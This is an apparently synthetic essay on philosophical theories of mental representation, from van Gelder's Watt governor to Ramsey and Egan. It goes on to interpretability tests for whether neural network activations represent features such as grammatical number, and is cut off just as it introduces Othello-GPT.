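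The program contains a number that stands for the speed and can be wrong. The dispute is over whether the angle of Watt's arms does the same thing. Van Gelder describes the arms with this equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine, n is the gearing between engine and spindle, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms, and r measures friction. The first term on the right is the outward effect of the spinning, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is the friction at the hinges.

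At a steady speed the arms come to rest at some angle. The left side and the friction term are then zero, so the spinning and gravity must balance:

cos θ = g / (l(nω)²)

If the arms are half a metre long, they settle at about 44 degrees when the spindle turns 50 times a minute and at about 60 degrees when it turns 60 times a minute. Anyone who can see the arms can work out the speed. Below about 42 turns a minute they hang straight down, so their angle doesn't show the speed.

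The match also fails while the speed is changing, because the arms take time to catch up. Van Gelder gave this as one reason to deny that the angle represents the speed. He also argued that correlation isn't enough for representation, and that the equations explain what the governor does without mentioning representation. His main reason was that the angle and the speed continuously affect each other, a relation he thought "much more subtle and complex than the notion of representation can handle".

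That last argument is weak, because two people haggling over a carpet also affect each other all the time, and each still has beliefs about the other. The lag doesn't support van Gelder's case much either. If the angle represents the speed, an angle that lags behind is briefly wrong, and a representation should be capable of being wrong.

William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, since it carries information about the speed and the valve uses it for that reason. If Watt had welded the arms at a fixed angle, the governor would have been useless. At least one admirer of van Gelder's argument had second thoughts after reading the reply and wrote about them in a blog post, *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015). But by Bechtel's standard, the metal strip in a thermostat represents the temperature. Anyone who denies that, as Facchin does, has to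 say that a representation must do more than carry information and be used for that reason.

Van Gelder used the governor, which he never claimed was cognitive, to suggest how cognitive tasks might be done without computation, so it matters whether the lesson carries over to harder tasks. In 2015, Randall Beer and Paul Williams studied a harder task using a simulated agent with a small evolved neural network. Two circles fall towards the agent, one after the other, and it has to catch or avoid the second depending on how its size compares with the first. Something in the network therefore has to preserve the first circle's size after the agent has finished with that circle, which the governor never has to do. Beer and Williams analysed the agent with equations like van Gelder's and also by tracking the information it carried from moment to moment, and learned something from both. So the fact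 that we can describe a system in equations without mentioning representation is poor evidence that nothing in it represents anything.

### Content as the mark of the cognitive

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argued in 2001 that cognitive processes must involve *non-derived* content. They were replying to Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who had imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up addresses in a notebook as other people recall them from memory. Clark and Chalmers counted the notebook as part of Otto's mind. Adams and Aizawa objected that the words in the notebook get their content from the conventions of the people who use them, while Otto's memories, like a frog's internal states, don't depend on conventions.

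This proposal distinguishes remembering an address from digesting lunch, though both are orderly processes inside a body. It also fits psychologists' interest in *what* a person remembers. In *The Human Stain*, Lyon and Keijzer describe an even stronger thesis, that cognition is a particular type of information processing, which in nature occurs in the brain of an agent, especially a human one. They contrast this thesis with later work, including Brooks's and van Gelder's.

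Adams and Aizawa admitted that they didn't know whether *every* state in a cognitive process must have non-derived content, although their slogan suggests that it must. Some states might work like punctuation marks, which organise a sentence without standing for anything.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that simple minds have any content. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) they accept that a frog's state varies with the presence of flies, but they argue that this isn't enough for content, since a tree's rings vary with its age without being true or false. They think nobody has explained how natural selection could turn such a correlation into something that can be true or false. They call this the hard problem of content. In their view, people acquire thoughts with content by growing up among others who speak and correct each other.

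They hold that the frog's state does have an object. Natural selection shaped frogs to respond to flies, so the frog is directed at flies, but it doesn't represent them as being any particular way. Mendelovici describes the reverse case, in which the uncle's dread has a content but no object.

Millikan would object that if snapping at a pellet is a failure, the frog is already subject to a standard, and misrepresentation needs nothing more. Hutto and Myin can answer that a failing heart also falls short of a standard without being mistaken about anything. That seems a fair answer for the frog, but it is less convincing for a rat planning a route to food it can't see or smell. The rat has no language, yet its choice depends on the location of food it can't respond to directly.

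William Ramsey thinks that some cognition involves representations, but he argued in 2017 against making them part of its definition. If cognition is representational by definition, researchers can't discover by experiment that it is. They are also tempted to lower their standards for what counts as a representation, because anyone who studies a process without obvious representations must either find some or stop calling the work cognitive science. And the definition would have excluded Brooks's approach before anyone had tested it. The natural alternative is to start from abilities such as remembering, recognising and planning, and to leave open how they work. But it isn't always clear which abilities to include, such as a plant's ability to turn towards the light.

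### The job description challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey asked what a thing must do inside a system to count as a representation. He called this the job description challenge. Dretske, Fodor and Millikan had worked on a different question, how a representation gets its content. Tonneau explains why Ramsey's question is troubling. We can describe a brain in physical terms, so we never strictly need to say that it contains representations, but if we use the word loosely enough, everything contains them.

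Ramsey thought some states meet the challenge. An animal's map does, because the animal uses it in place of the terrain. The internal states of an adding machine do too, because they have to stand for numbers for the machine to be adding. But a cell that fires when an edge appears, and makes another cell fire, may only relay a cause.

Neuroscientists nevertheless say that cells in the visual cortex represent edges. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) reports Ramsey's complaint that this misuses the word, because these cells don't meet the usual criteria for representation, such as having a determinate content. It also suggests that the usage persists because it is convenient. An edge affects the cell through reflected light, the retina and other cells, and saying that the cell represents the edge gives researchers a reason to study the edge and ignore everything in between.

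In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, Middlebrooks (2025) interviewed Luis Favela and Edouard Machery about a survey that drew about 800 responses from neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, among others. Respondents read descriptions of experiments, such as one in which part of a person's brain became active at the sight of a face. They rated on a seven-point scale whether the activity was about the face, conveyed information about it or represented it. Many chose answers near the middle. Neuroscientists were extremely unwilling to say that brain activity *misrepresented* anything, even if activity associated with faces occurred when someone saw a house. Machery concludes that they don't distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke, which indicates fire but can't misrepresent it. Favela would like to drop the word "representation",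 though he compares it to "gene", a term whose looseness may have helped different kinds of biologists talk to each other.

### Causal mediators and inferred maps

To decide what a response represents, neuroscientists look for evidence that it is sensitive to a feature, specific to that feature, unaffected by other features, and functional (Pohl and colleagues, 2026). A functional response makes information about the feature available to other processes, such as those that produce movement. A classic example is the response to faces in the fusiform face area, a region towards the back of the brain.

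In a 2026 paper, Ramsey and the neuroscientist John Krakauer criticised an earlier statement of this account. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary, they argue that we gain nothing in explanation or prediction by calling a neural state a representation rather than a causal mediator, meaning a state through which one thing brings about another.

When someone presses a doorbell's button, for example, current flows through a wire and makes the bell ring. The current flows only when the button is pressed, and it flows in the same way whoever presses it. An electrician who knows this can predict when the bell will ring and repair it when it doesn't. Adding that the current represents a thumb wouldn't help with either task.

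Krakauer and Ramsey want evidence about how higher-level computations use the state. *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*, a preprint directed at the same account, accepts that representations exist at a cognitive level but denies that anyone has compelling evidence for them in neurons. In the discussion with Middlebrooks, Krakauer said that a week on a neurology ward would end anyone's doubts about mental representation, because injury and disease can selectively take it away. But he thinks most intelligent behaviour doesn't need it. He contrasts people, who imagine Narnia and contemplate black holes, with an arctic fox, which survives without worrying about what ice is. The example is less clear than it looks, because the fox may still remember where the ice was thin.

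In *Evidence for Representation*, Aizawa points out that scientists also infer representations from behaviour. B. F. Skinner had objected in 1957 that psychologists invent ideas to fit the behaviour they want to explain, so the ideas explain nothing. Aizawa replies that good science often posits something unobserved because it would explain what people have observed, which he calls abduction. He finds it in Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's Nobel Prize-winning work on how nerves carry impulses. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman inferred from how rats ran through mazes that they had cognitive maps. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from cells in the rat's hippocampus that they took to represent the animal's position and orientation.

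Tolman drew his inference 23 years before those recordings, so he can't have mistaken a correlation in a single cell for a map. But abduction, as Aizawa defines it, doesn't include a way to choose between rival explanations, and Krakauer and Ramsey offer a rival, that the rat may contain only a chain of causes leading from what it senses to where it runs. Ordinary maze running might not decide between the two. A rat taking a short cut it had never run before would be better evidence, and Tolman reported that some of his rats did this when he blocked their usual path. A map in Ramsey's sense would produce this behaviour too, so Ramsey and Aizawa may disagree less about rats than about single neurons.

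In the same collection, Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan would take the emphasis off single neurons. They understand neural representations as hidden structures that govern the whole animal's behaviour and could take many physical forms. Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini, by contrast, argued in 2018 that neuroscientists already observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory. Drayson rejects this in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits* (2025), holding that our reasons for believing in representations are only as good as our support for the theories that posit them. That seems right, because an electrode records voltages, and only a theory connects those voltages with the rat's position.

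### Egan on content as a gloss

Frances Egan believes the internal states in these theories are real but their content explains nothing. One of her examples is a mechanism in David Marr's theory of vision. It blurs an image slightly and then calculates where the brightness changes most abruptly, which usually happens at the edges of things. In a world where abrupt changes came from shadows, the mechanism would do the same calculation, but scientists would say it represented shadows. Egan concludes that how the system works depends on the mathematical function it computes, not on the content.

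Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, sets out the two conditions that Egan thinks content would have to meet to be part of a scientific explanation. Scientists would have to tell internal states apart partly by their content, and some natural relation would have to determine that content independently of anyone's purposes. Egan thinks neither condition is met. Activity that correlates with faces also correlates with face-like shapes, or with two dots above a curved line. Researchers write "face" because face recognition is what interests them and their readers. She calls this description a gloss on the theory, which itself consists of the mathematical function, the structures and steps that compute it, and the regular correlations between internal states and things outside.

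Scientists still need the gloss. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies discuss Egan's 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation* and say that the gloss connects a calculation with the ability researchers set out to explain. They add that it picks out the part of the causal chain that matters to researchers and can hold a place for later discoveries.

Heemskerk accepts Egan's two conditions and argues that some research meets them. His example is a 2017 study in which Le Chang and Doris Tsao recorded from about 200 cells in face-selective areas of the macaque brain. Each cell responded to differences along one dimension, a particular combination of facial features, and ignored other differences. Two quite different faces could therefore produce the same response in one cell, but the researchers could reconstruct the face on the screen from the responses of all the cells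 together. Heemskerk concludes that what the system can discriminate and decode determines the content, regardless of which description researchers find convenient. In his view, a change in that content would also be a change in the system, because it would affect how, or how well, the monkey recognised faces.

This is a good answer to the suggestion that "face" is merely the most readable label, since two dots above a curved line could not account for such detailed responses. Egan could still accept every measurement, because her theory already includes correlations between internal states and the world, and she can say that "content" is a convenient name for them. Also, a computer's ability to reconstruct a face from the monkey's cells doesn't show that the monkey's brain uses the same information.

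Mace and Roskies object to Egan's realism about vehicles. Brain signals don't come sorted into vehicles, so researchers look for activity that correlates with something, such as the onset of a cue, and provisionally treat that thing as what the activity represents. They then revise both the content and the vehicle, perhaps starting with how often a cell fires and ending with the timing of its spikes or the activity of a whole population of cells. Mace and Roskies think content is too central to this process to be a gloss outside the theory. Egan can reply that how researchers find something doesn't settle what it is, and Mace and Roskies allow that a finished theory might describe some of the brain in purely causal terms. But nobody has a finished theory, and Mace and Roskies are right that a realist about vehicles needs some account of how to pick them out.

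### The uncle's dread

Suppose the uncle's dread has neither object nor content. He lies awake listening to pipes he has slept through for years. When he tries to think about last summer, he remembers the day the car broke down.

If every cognitive state must have content, the dread is not part of his cognition and only disturbs his attention and memory from outside. But Adams and Aizawa left room for cognitive states that, like punctuation, have a function but no content. The dread might be one of these if it regularly helps determine what he notices and recalls.

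The dread more easily counts as cognitive on an account like van Gelder's. An equation for the uncle's attention could include a variable for dread that didn't stand for anything, just as the equation for the governor includes friction. But it could also include a variable for caffeine, so if a place in the equations is enough, the caffeine in his blood is cognitive too. Hutto and Myin have a stricter standard, because they treat even basic cognition as directed at something. For them, the dread could at most be part of a larger activity that has an object, such as listening to the pipes.

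Ramsey's approach starts from attention and memory and asks what explains them. The dread could then be cognitive without meeting the job description challenge, since it might be a causal mediator between the coffee and the listening. Egan would agree that it doesn't need content. If an explanation of attention includes a quantity that makes people quicker to notice noises, and that quantity is dread, then dread has as good a place in cognitive theory as an edge detector. For Egan, a psychologist who says that dread represents threat is adding a gloss, and so is a neuroscientist who says that a cell represents an edge.

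Aizawa's way of reasoning could instead lead us to infer that the uncle does represent danger, since he behaves rather like a man who thinks he is in danger. But a general increase in alertness would explain the same behaviour without requiring a representation.

Zina Ward's work suggests another way the dread might have content. Sprevak and Fallon report her view that, to count as a representation and not just a trigger, a directive state such as a motor command must bring about its outcome in a way that isn't tied to one specific behaviour. The uncle's dread makes him listen, remember breakdowns and check the locks. If all of this serves one outcome, such as being ready for trouble, the dread looks like an instruction to be on guard. Its content would then be something he could carry out or fail to carry out, but not something that could be true or false. If the effects serve no common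 outcome, the dread isn't an instruction.

Whether a contentless dread is cognitive depends on whether we classify states by what they represent or by what they do. The best reason to classify them by what they represent is that this separates thinking from the many things that merely affect it, such as fevers and coffee. The best reason to classify them by what they do is that we can study how dread changes attention and memory without first settling what gives any state its content, which philosophers have failed to do in more than forty years.

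Classifying states by what they do seems to work better for the dread, provided that it doesn't also count the caffeine as cognitive. One difference is that other mental states can affect the dread in an orderly way. If the uncle turns on the light and sees an empty room, his dread may fade and he may stop listening to the pipes, but the caffeine will stay in his blood for hours whatever he sees.

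## Testing whether a network's activations represent a feature

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial neural network, change any of them and see whether the network's behavior changes. Nobody can adjust the uncle's dread slightly in the same way to see whether he still listens to the pipes. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that the only limit on access to a network's activations is how much computing the tools require. This access gives philosophers a chance to test theories of content by experiment.

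The philosopher Jacqueline Harding worked out how such experiments might go in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). In one hypothetical example, engineers train BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. Testing this explanation requires knowing what it would mean for BERT to represent a word as a verb. The engineers' loose sense of "representation" doesn't help, because it applies to every activation.

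### Harding's criteria

Harding suggests that a pattern of activations represents a feature if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the feature.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the feature.

She uses "pattern" to mean all the activations that one part of a network produces across the inputs of a task. A single activation carries no information on its own, just as you learn nothing from one ring of a bell unless you know when the bell rings and when it doesn't.

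Harding took the criteria from existing theories of content, including Shea's, and offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. She also fixes the task in advance, so a pattern represents something only relative to that task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts this for particular experiments but not for a general account of representation. Interpretability researchers have adopted the criteria. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), for example, use them in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* to say when activations count as representations.

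### Reading number off an activation

Millière and Buckner use grammatical number to explain the tests. An English verb agrees with its subject, so "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would choose "is". The hypothesis is that some activation in the model represents the subject as singular or plural.

To test the information criterion, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation as input and predicts whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The researcher trains the probe on labeled sentences and then tests it on new ones.

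Real activations have thousands of entries, but suppose this one has two, and that for "The keys to the cabinet" it is *x* = (1, 3). Suppose also that the probe has learned the direction *d* = (0.6, 0.8), which is a unit vector, meaning that its length is 1. The probe multiplies the entries of *x* by those of *d* and adds the results:

*x*·*d* = (1 × 0.6) + (3 × 0.8) = 3

A positive score means plural and a negative score means singular. A standard formula, 1/(1 + *e*⁻³), turns the score of 3 into a probability of about 95 per cent that the subject is plural. For "The key to the cabinet" the activation might be (−2.6, −1.8), which scores −3 and gives a probability of about 5 per cent. The probe needs both entries, so neither represents number on its own.

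The probe's results also put a lower limit on how much information the activations carry. If half the test sentences have plural subjects, the uncertainty about grammatical number is 1 bit. If the probe gives a probability of 95 per cent to the right answer every time, its average loss is −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.07 bits. The activations then carry at least 1 − 0.07 = 0.93 bits about number. They may carry more, since another probe might have a lower loss. Harding counts the information criterion as met when researchers can find a probe whose loss is low enough.

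If a theory bases content on information alone, the experiment could stop once a probe succeeds. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that such a theory raises no special obstacle to language models representing the world. But a successful probe can mislead in several ways.

A probe may have memorised its training examples. A large enough probe can learn that "keys" and "dogs" go with one answer and "key" and "dog" with the other, whatever the network has done with those words. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang described a control in 2019 in which the researcher gives each word a random label and trains another probe of the same kind to predict the labels. If it does nearly as well as the probe for grammatical number, the original result reflects the probe more than the network. *Conditional probing* (2021) instead measures how much information an activation adds to a baseline. If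 a probe could read number just as well from the vector each word had before it entered the first layer, the later layers would have added nothing. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021), which introduces software for running such checks, warns that probing without them can lead to "premature or incorrect claims".

A probe may also learn something that correlates with the feature, which is a practical form of the disjunction problem. If the subject comes just before the verb in every training sentence, a probe for the number of the nearest noun will give the same results as a probe for the number of the subject. Sentences that begin "The keys to the cabinet" distinguish the two, but the researcher has to think to include them.

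### Probes for truth

The same problem affected probes that several research groups had trained to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, hoping to find out what the model believed. In a 2024 paper that Millière and Buckner describe, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested popular methods of this kind. They found that probes that had learned to sort a set of statements into true and false did worse than chance on the negations of those statements.

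A probe that had learned nothing would be right about half the time, so scoring below chance is more informative than scoring at chance. Suppose a probe responds to whether a sentence links things that usually go together, such as Paris and the capital of France. It will correctly accept "Paris is the capital of France", but it will also accept "Paris is not the capital of France", which is false, and reject "Rome is not the capital of France", which is true. So it gets the negated sentences backwards. Millière and Buckner suggest that the probes had learned to detect something like whether a sentence is simple, positive and of the sort found on Wikipedia.

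The result applies to the methods Levinstein and Herrmann tested, and doesn't rule out that another probe could find a representation of truth. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they argued that an internal state that worked like a belief should be accurate, fit logically with other such states, be readable in the same way across different subjects, and guide what the model says. They thought existing methods didn't meet this standard. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark among attempts to find a representation of truth that affects a model's processing, not just one that can be read from its activations. Keeling and Street argued in 2025 that all three main ways of measuring a model's degrees of belief, including asking it how confident it is, are unreliable.

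### Erasing number

Even a perfect probe for number could find information that the network doesn't use. Similarly, a rat's brain might carry information about the texture of a maze's walls while the rat finds its way by smell. To test the use criterion, the researcher has to change the activation and see whether the verb changes.

The simplest intervention erases whatever the activation has along the direction *d*:

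*x*′ = *x* − (*x*·*d*)*d*

For the toy activation, this gives:

*x*′ = (1, 3) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 0.6)

The new activation scores 0 on the probe, which now gives each answer a probability of 50 per cent. The researcher replaces *x* with *x*′ and lets the later layers run as usual. If those layers were using *d* for number, the model should now be worse at choosing between "is" and "are". Lasri and colleagues found in a 2022 experiment of this sort that erasing information about number made a model worse at agreement.

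How the model gets worse after an intervention matters. One of the reviewers of Harding's paper supplied an example in which a model initially gives 99 per cent probability to "is" and 1 per cent to "are". If it gives 50 per cent to each after the intervention, that is evidence that it was using information about grammatical number. If it instead gives 99 per cent to "was" and 1 per cent to "were", it may be doing badly at the task, but it still favours the singular verb, so the intervention has damaged something else.

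The toy activation shows how this could happen. Suppose the direction (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to *d*, carries tense, with positive scores meaning present. The original activation scores 1 for tense, and so does *x*′, so erasing *d* leaves tense alone. Suppose the researcher then mistakes (0, 1) for the direction of number. Erasing that direction from the original activation gives (1, 0), which still scores 0.6 for plural but −0.8 for tense. The model would probably still prefer plural verbs, but might switch from "are" to "were". A careless researcher could conclude from the plural verbs that the model doesn't use number, or take the change in the verb as proof that it does.

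Harding therefore requires an intervention to reduce the information about number and leave other information roughly unchanged. Both are hard to achieve. The probe isn't part of the network. It only stands in for the later layers, which might extract number in some other way. So she asks that the intervention work against *every* successful probe that is a plausible stand-in. In practice, researchers can train several. In 2022, Tucker and colleagues found a method that takes less computation. They set random entries of the activation to zero while training a probe, so that it learns to find number wherever the activation stores it.

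Researchers can't check that an intervention leaves everything else unchanged, but they can check the features they think of, such as tense and sentence structure. They can also compare the effect with that of erasing a random direction, as Elazar and colleagues did in 2020. If erasing a random direction harms agreement as much as erasing the direction for number, the direction for number has no special role in agreement. Some features may be so closely tied together that no intervention can change one without the other. Harding thinks that in some such cases it may be indeterminate which feature the activations represent. That seems right, and the indeterminacy is no worse than in the case of the frog, whose internal state represents food on some accounts and small moving things on others.

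If these tests succeed, they show that information about grammatical number in the activation helps the network produce the right verb. They don't show that the activation is correct or incorrect about anything. A doorbell's wire also carries information about whether the button is being pressed, and that information makes the bell ring, but we don't need to say that the wire represents the thumb pressing the button.

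### Correcting an error

Harding's remaining test concerns a model's mistakes. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". It may have misidentified the subject as plural, or it may have correctly identified it as singular and chosen the wrong verb for some other reason.

Millière and Buckner describe how to decide between them. The researcher first runs the probe on the activation. If it is (1, 3), the probe says plural, which fits the idea that the model had the number wrong. The researcher then corrects the activation by moving it the same distance to the other side:

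*x*″ = *x* − 2(*x*·*d*)*d* = (1, 3) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−2.6, −1.8)

The corrected activation scores −3 for number, the same as for an ordinary singular subject, and still scores 1 for tense. If the model now outputs "is", that is good but not conclusive evidence that it had misrepresented the subject as plural. If it still outputs "are", the mistake probably had another cause. The same test would apply to BERT and the waltzes. If moving the activation from "verb" to "noun" made BERT more likely to accept the sentence, that would support the researcher's explanation.

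The correction experiment is useful, but it is less clear that it tests for representation. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) thinks that information and use help determine what a state represents, whereas misrepresentation is a possibility that any good theory of content has to allow for. On this view, Harding's third criterion is more a test of the theory than of the network. Millière and Buckner agree with Chalmers, saying that the experiment can support a claim about misrepresentation only when a theory already specifies what the activation is supposed to represent.

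Suppose damp gets into the doorbell's wiring and the bell rings when nobody is there. Stopping the current stops the bell, so correcting the wire improves the doorbell's performance, as the test requires. But anyone who denied that the wire represented a thumb will still deny it. We assume that the bell is supposed to ring only when someone presses the button, then use the experiment to find which part is at fault when it rings at other times.

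For a language model, this assumption usually rests on function. Training rewards a model for predicting the next word, and it can't do that well without keeping track of the subject's number, so training plausibly gives some activations the function of carrying that information. Theories of function differ on which errors count as misrepresentations. If the model gets the number wrong only because the sentence is unlike anything in its training, some theories imply that the activation did what it was supposed to do and the error was due to the environment.

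Other philosophers would leave out the third criterion. *Representation in large language models* argues that representation and misrepresentation don't by themselves explain a system's successes and failures, so a list of signs of representation needn't mention misrepresentation. Herrmann and Levinstein call the criterion redundant for their purposes, presumably because a state that has to be accurate to count as a belief is already one that could be inaccurate. They may be right that it shouldn't be a separate criterion, but the experiment is still worth doing because it can show why a model chose the wrong verb.

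### Matching a whole procedure

The tests so far cover one feature at a time, but an explanation of what a network does usually involves several features and steps. Causal abstraction is a way to test the whole explanation at once.

Geiger and colleagues use the example of a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the shapes are related in the same way as the faces. The answer is yes for two diamonds with two smiling faces, because both pairs match, and for a diamond and a square with a smile and a frown, because both pairs differ. The answer is no for two diamonds with a smile and a frown, because only the shapes match. An obvious procedure is to check whether the shapes match, check whether the faces match, and then compare the two answers.

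Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand that follows this procedure. The two faces are *a* and *b*, each 1 for a smile or 0 for a frown, and two of the network's units compute max(0, *a* − *b*) and max(0, *b* − *a*). Both units are 0 when the faces match, and one is 1 and the other 0 when they differ. So whether the two units are equal corresponds to the step in the procedure that checks whether the faces match.

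The correspondence also has to survive interventions. Suppose a researcher shows the network two smiling faces but sets one of the two units to 1. The network should then give the answer that the procedure would give if someone overruled it and insisted that the faces differed. In general, the requirement is:

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i))

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the procedure and *i* is an intervention on the network. The function τ translates the network's states into steps of the procedure, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the procedure. The equation means we get the same result whether we intervene on the network, run it and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and run the procedure with it. When this holds for all the relevant interventions, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network.

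Geiger and another team reported in 2024 that they couldn't match the steps of the procedure to groups of units in a network that had learned the puzzle by training. They succeeded after rotating the space of activations, which means describing the same activations by their positions along new directions. For example, if we describe the toy activation (1, 3) by its scores for number and tense instead of its two entries, it becomes (3, 1), and each entry now stands for one feature.

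In the hand-built network, the units for the faces meet all of Harding's criteria. They vary with whether the faces match, the network uses them, and they are wrong when the researcher sets one of them to 1 when both faces are smiling. But the researcher causes the only error here, and could cause the same sort of error in a doorbell.

A more serious difficulty is that the definition allows any translation that loses no information, not just modest ones like rotation. Suppose a circuit checks whether the shapes match but never checks the faces separately. It gets its final answer directly from all four inputs, perhaps from a table with a row for each combination. When the shapes match, we can infer that the faces match if the answer is yes and differ if it is no. So we can combine the shape check and the final answer into a variable for whether the faces match, and "find" a step the circuit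 never takes. To intervene on this variable, we would have to replace the rules by which parts of the circuit work, but the definition allows that too.

Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under broad conditions, for any algorithm that solves a task and any network that solves it, some translation makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. As Geiger and colleagues explain the theorem, the network must be large enough for the algorithm to fit inside it, and its layers must lose roughly no information. If causal abstraction were enough for a network to count as carrying out an algorithm, a network that solved the puzzle would be carrying out every procedure that solves it. Structural correspondence faced the same problem with the pebbles on the frog's bank, but here the match also holds under interventions.

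One response is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations and other linear ones. Much current research does this. It is reasonable to suspect that later layers can easily use only what a simple formula can extract, but this is a guess. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues trained small networks that stored sequences of symbols in a way no linear translation captures. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model when they wrote, but one might turn up. We wouldn't want to say that the model represented nothing just because our restriction excluded it.

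They prefer to respond by testing the variable on new cases. Suppose a child has solved the puzzle with shapes and faces, and we then give her shapes and arrows. If she was using the general procedure, she only needs to see whether the arrows point the same way and carry on as before. Similarly, if the variable we found in a network takes the right value for arrows, and changing it changes the answer as it did for faces, we have some reason to think the network uses it. A variable we cobbled together from one set of examples is unlikely to pass this test. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear translations and found that locating such variables helped them predict what language models would do on altered versions of a task.

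This seems a better safeguard than a rule about which translations to allow, because a proposed explanation can fail it. The theorem still matters, since someone could always construct another translation that fits the new cases too. But that would be a new explanation made after the results were in, which researchers in any science have grounds to distrust. Sutter and colleagues also proved that the strange translations exist but found them very hard to produce in practice.

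### Different standards for "representation"

Researchers run these tests for different purposes. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels at which people talk about representations. At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, or in a form the system could easily use. At Level 3, the system must actually use it.

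The retina illustrates the difference between Levels 1 and 2. Its signals contain the information that there is a cat in front of you, but the brain has to process them extensively before a simple decoder could read "cat" off them. A linear probe for number is already a Level 2 test, because it checks for information that is in a convenient form and concerns something that matters to the task. Erasing number is a Level 3 test.

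Baker and colleagues don't think the higher levels are more correct. Someone comparing two ways of training a network may only want to know how much information each preserves, and Level 1 is enough for that. But at Level 1 your heart rate represents your anxiety, and nothing counts as a misrepresentation. In their example, a person wearing glasses that flip the image reaches left for a cup that is on the right. We would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is, yet its states carry as much information about the cup as anyone else's. As with the two frogs whose detectors worked in opposite ways, we can tell which system is making mistakes only from how it uses its states.

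The standards that Pohl and colleagues describe for neuroscience don't correspond one-to-one to these levels. A direction for number would be *sensitive* if the activation moved along it when "key" became "keys", and *specific* if it didn't respond just as much to tense. It would be unaffected by other features if it gave "keys" the same score in a short sentence and a long one. It would be *functional* if it made the information available to whatever chooses the verb. The middle two requirements are stricter than anything at Level 1 and would expose a probe that had learned the number of the nearest noun. But without a theory of function, an activation could meet all four requirements and still be unable to misrepresent anything.

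Poth and Schuster claimed in 2026 that AI uses a different concept of representation. That is plausible for computer scientists who work at Level 1, and if they do mean something different, they aren't wrong to apply the word to every layer of a network. But the claim doesn't fit a researcher who says that BERT rejected a sentence because it mistook a noun for a verb. That explanation works only if BERT has a state that can be wrong, so it requires the stricter concept, however the researcher's field uses the word.

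### James's four cases in a network

These tests resemble the ones James proposed in 1885. He asked whether a feeling resembled a reality and whether it operated on that reality. Once researchers have shown that a pattern of activations carries information about number, they can ask two similar questions about the activation for a single sentence. For "The key to the cabinets", the cases are:

| Does the activation score as singular? | Does it affect the verb? | What happens | James's nearest case |
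|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model says "is" because the activation has the number right | Knowledge |
| Yes | No | The activation has the number right, but the model chooses the verb in some other way | Dream |
| No | Yes | The model says "are" because the activation has the number wrong | Error |
| No | No | The activation has the number wrong, and it makes no difference | A merely subjective state |

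A probe alone can't distinguish the first row from the second, but erasing grammatical number from the activations can. James wanted to know what a dreamer did on waking for a similar reason. The correction experiment tests for the third row. James also needed a critic who could say what was real, and here the researcher who labels sentences as singular or plural plays that role.

The comparison fails in other ways. The 1885 formula requires a feeling to *resemble* what it knows, but the numbers (−2.6, −1.8) don't resemble a singular subject. The network could have used the opposite direction for singular subjects just as well if its later layers had learned to read it that way. By 1909, James judged an idea by whether it works, which is closer to what these experiments measure. Also, a man who pokes a fire acts on the fire itself, whereas the activation acts on the verb, which is related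 to the subject, rather than on the subject. James's later view allows for this too.

James always assumed that only conscious states can know anything. These experiments provide no evidence about whether a network is conscious, so even if a model's results fell in the first row every time, they wouldn't show that it had knowledge in his sense. The difference is greatest in the last row, where the activation gives the wrong number and affects nothing. James insisted that a feeling which knows nothing is still a feeling, with a quality of its own, but these tests give us no reason to say the same of such an activation.

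## Whether networks trained on text or game moves represent a world

Whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural is a fact about the text that a language model receives. The text contains words for keys and cabinets but not the objects themselves, so it is harder to see how a network could represent those objects. Much of the debate about this started with a simpler network, whose only input was lists of moves in the board game Othello.

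### Othello-GPT

Two people play Othello on a board of 64 squares, starting with two black and two white discs in the centre. Players take turns placing a disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of their own, then turn the trapped discs over. One move can change the colour of several discs, so someone who reads only the list of moves has to work out what the board looks like.

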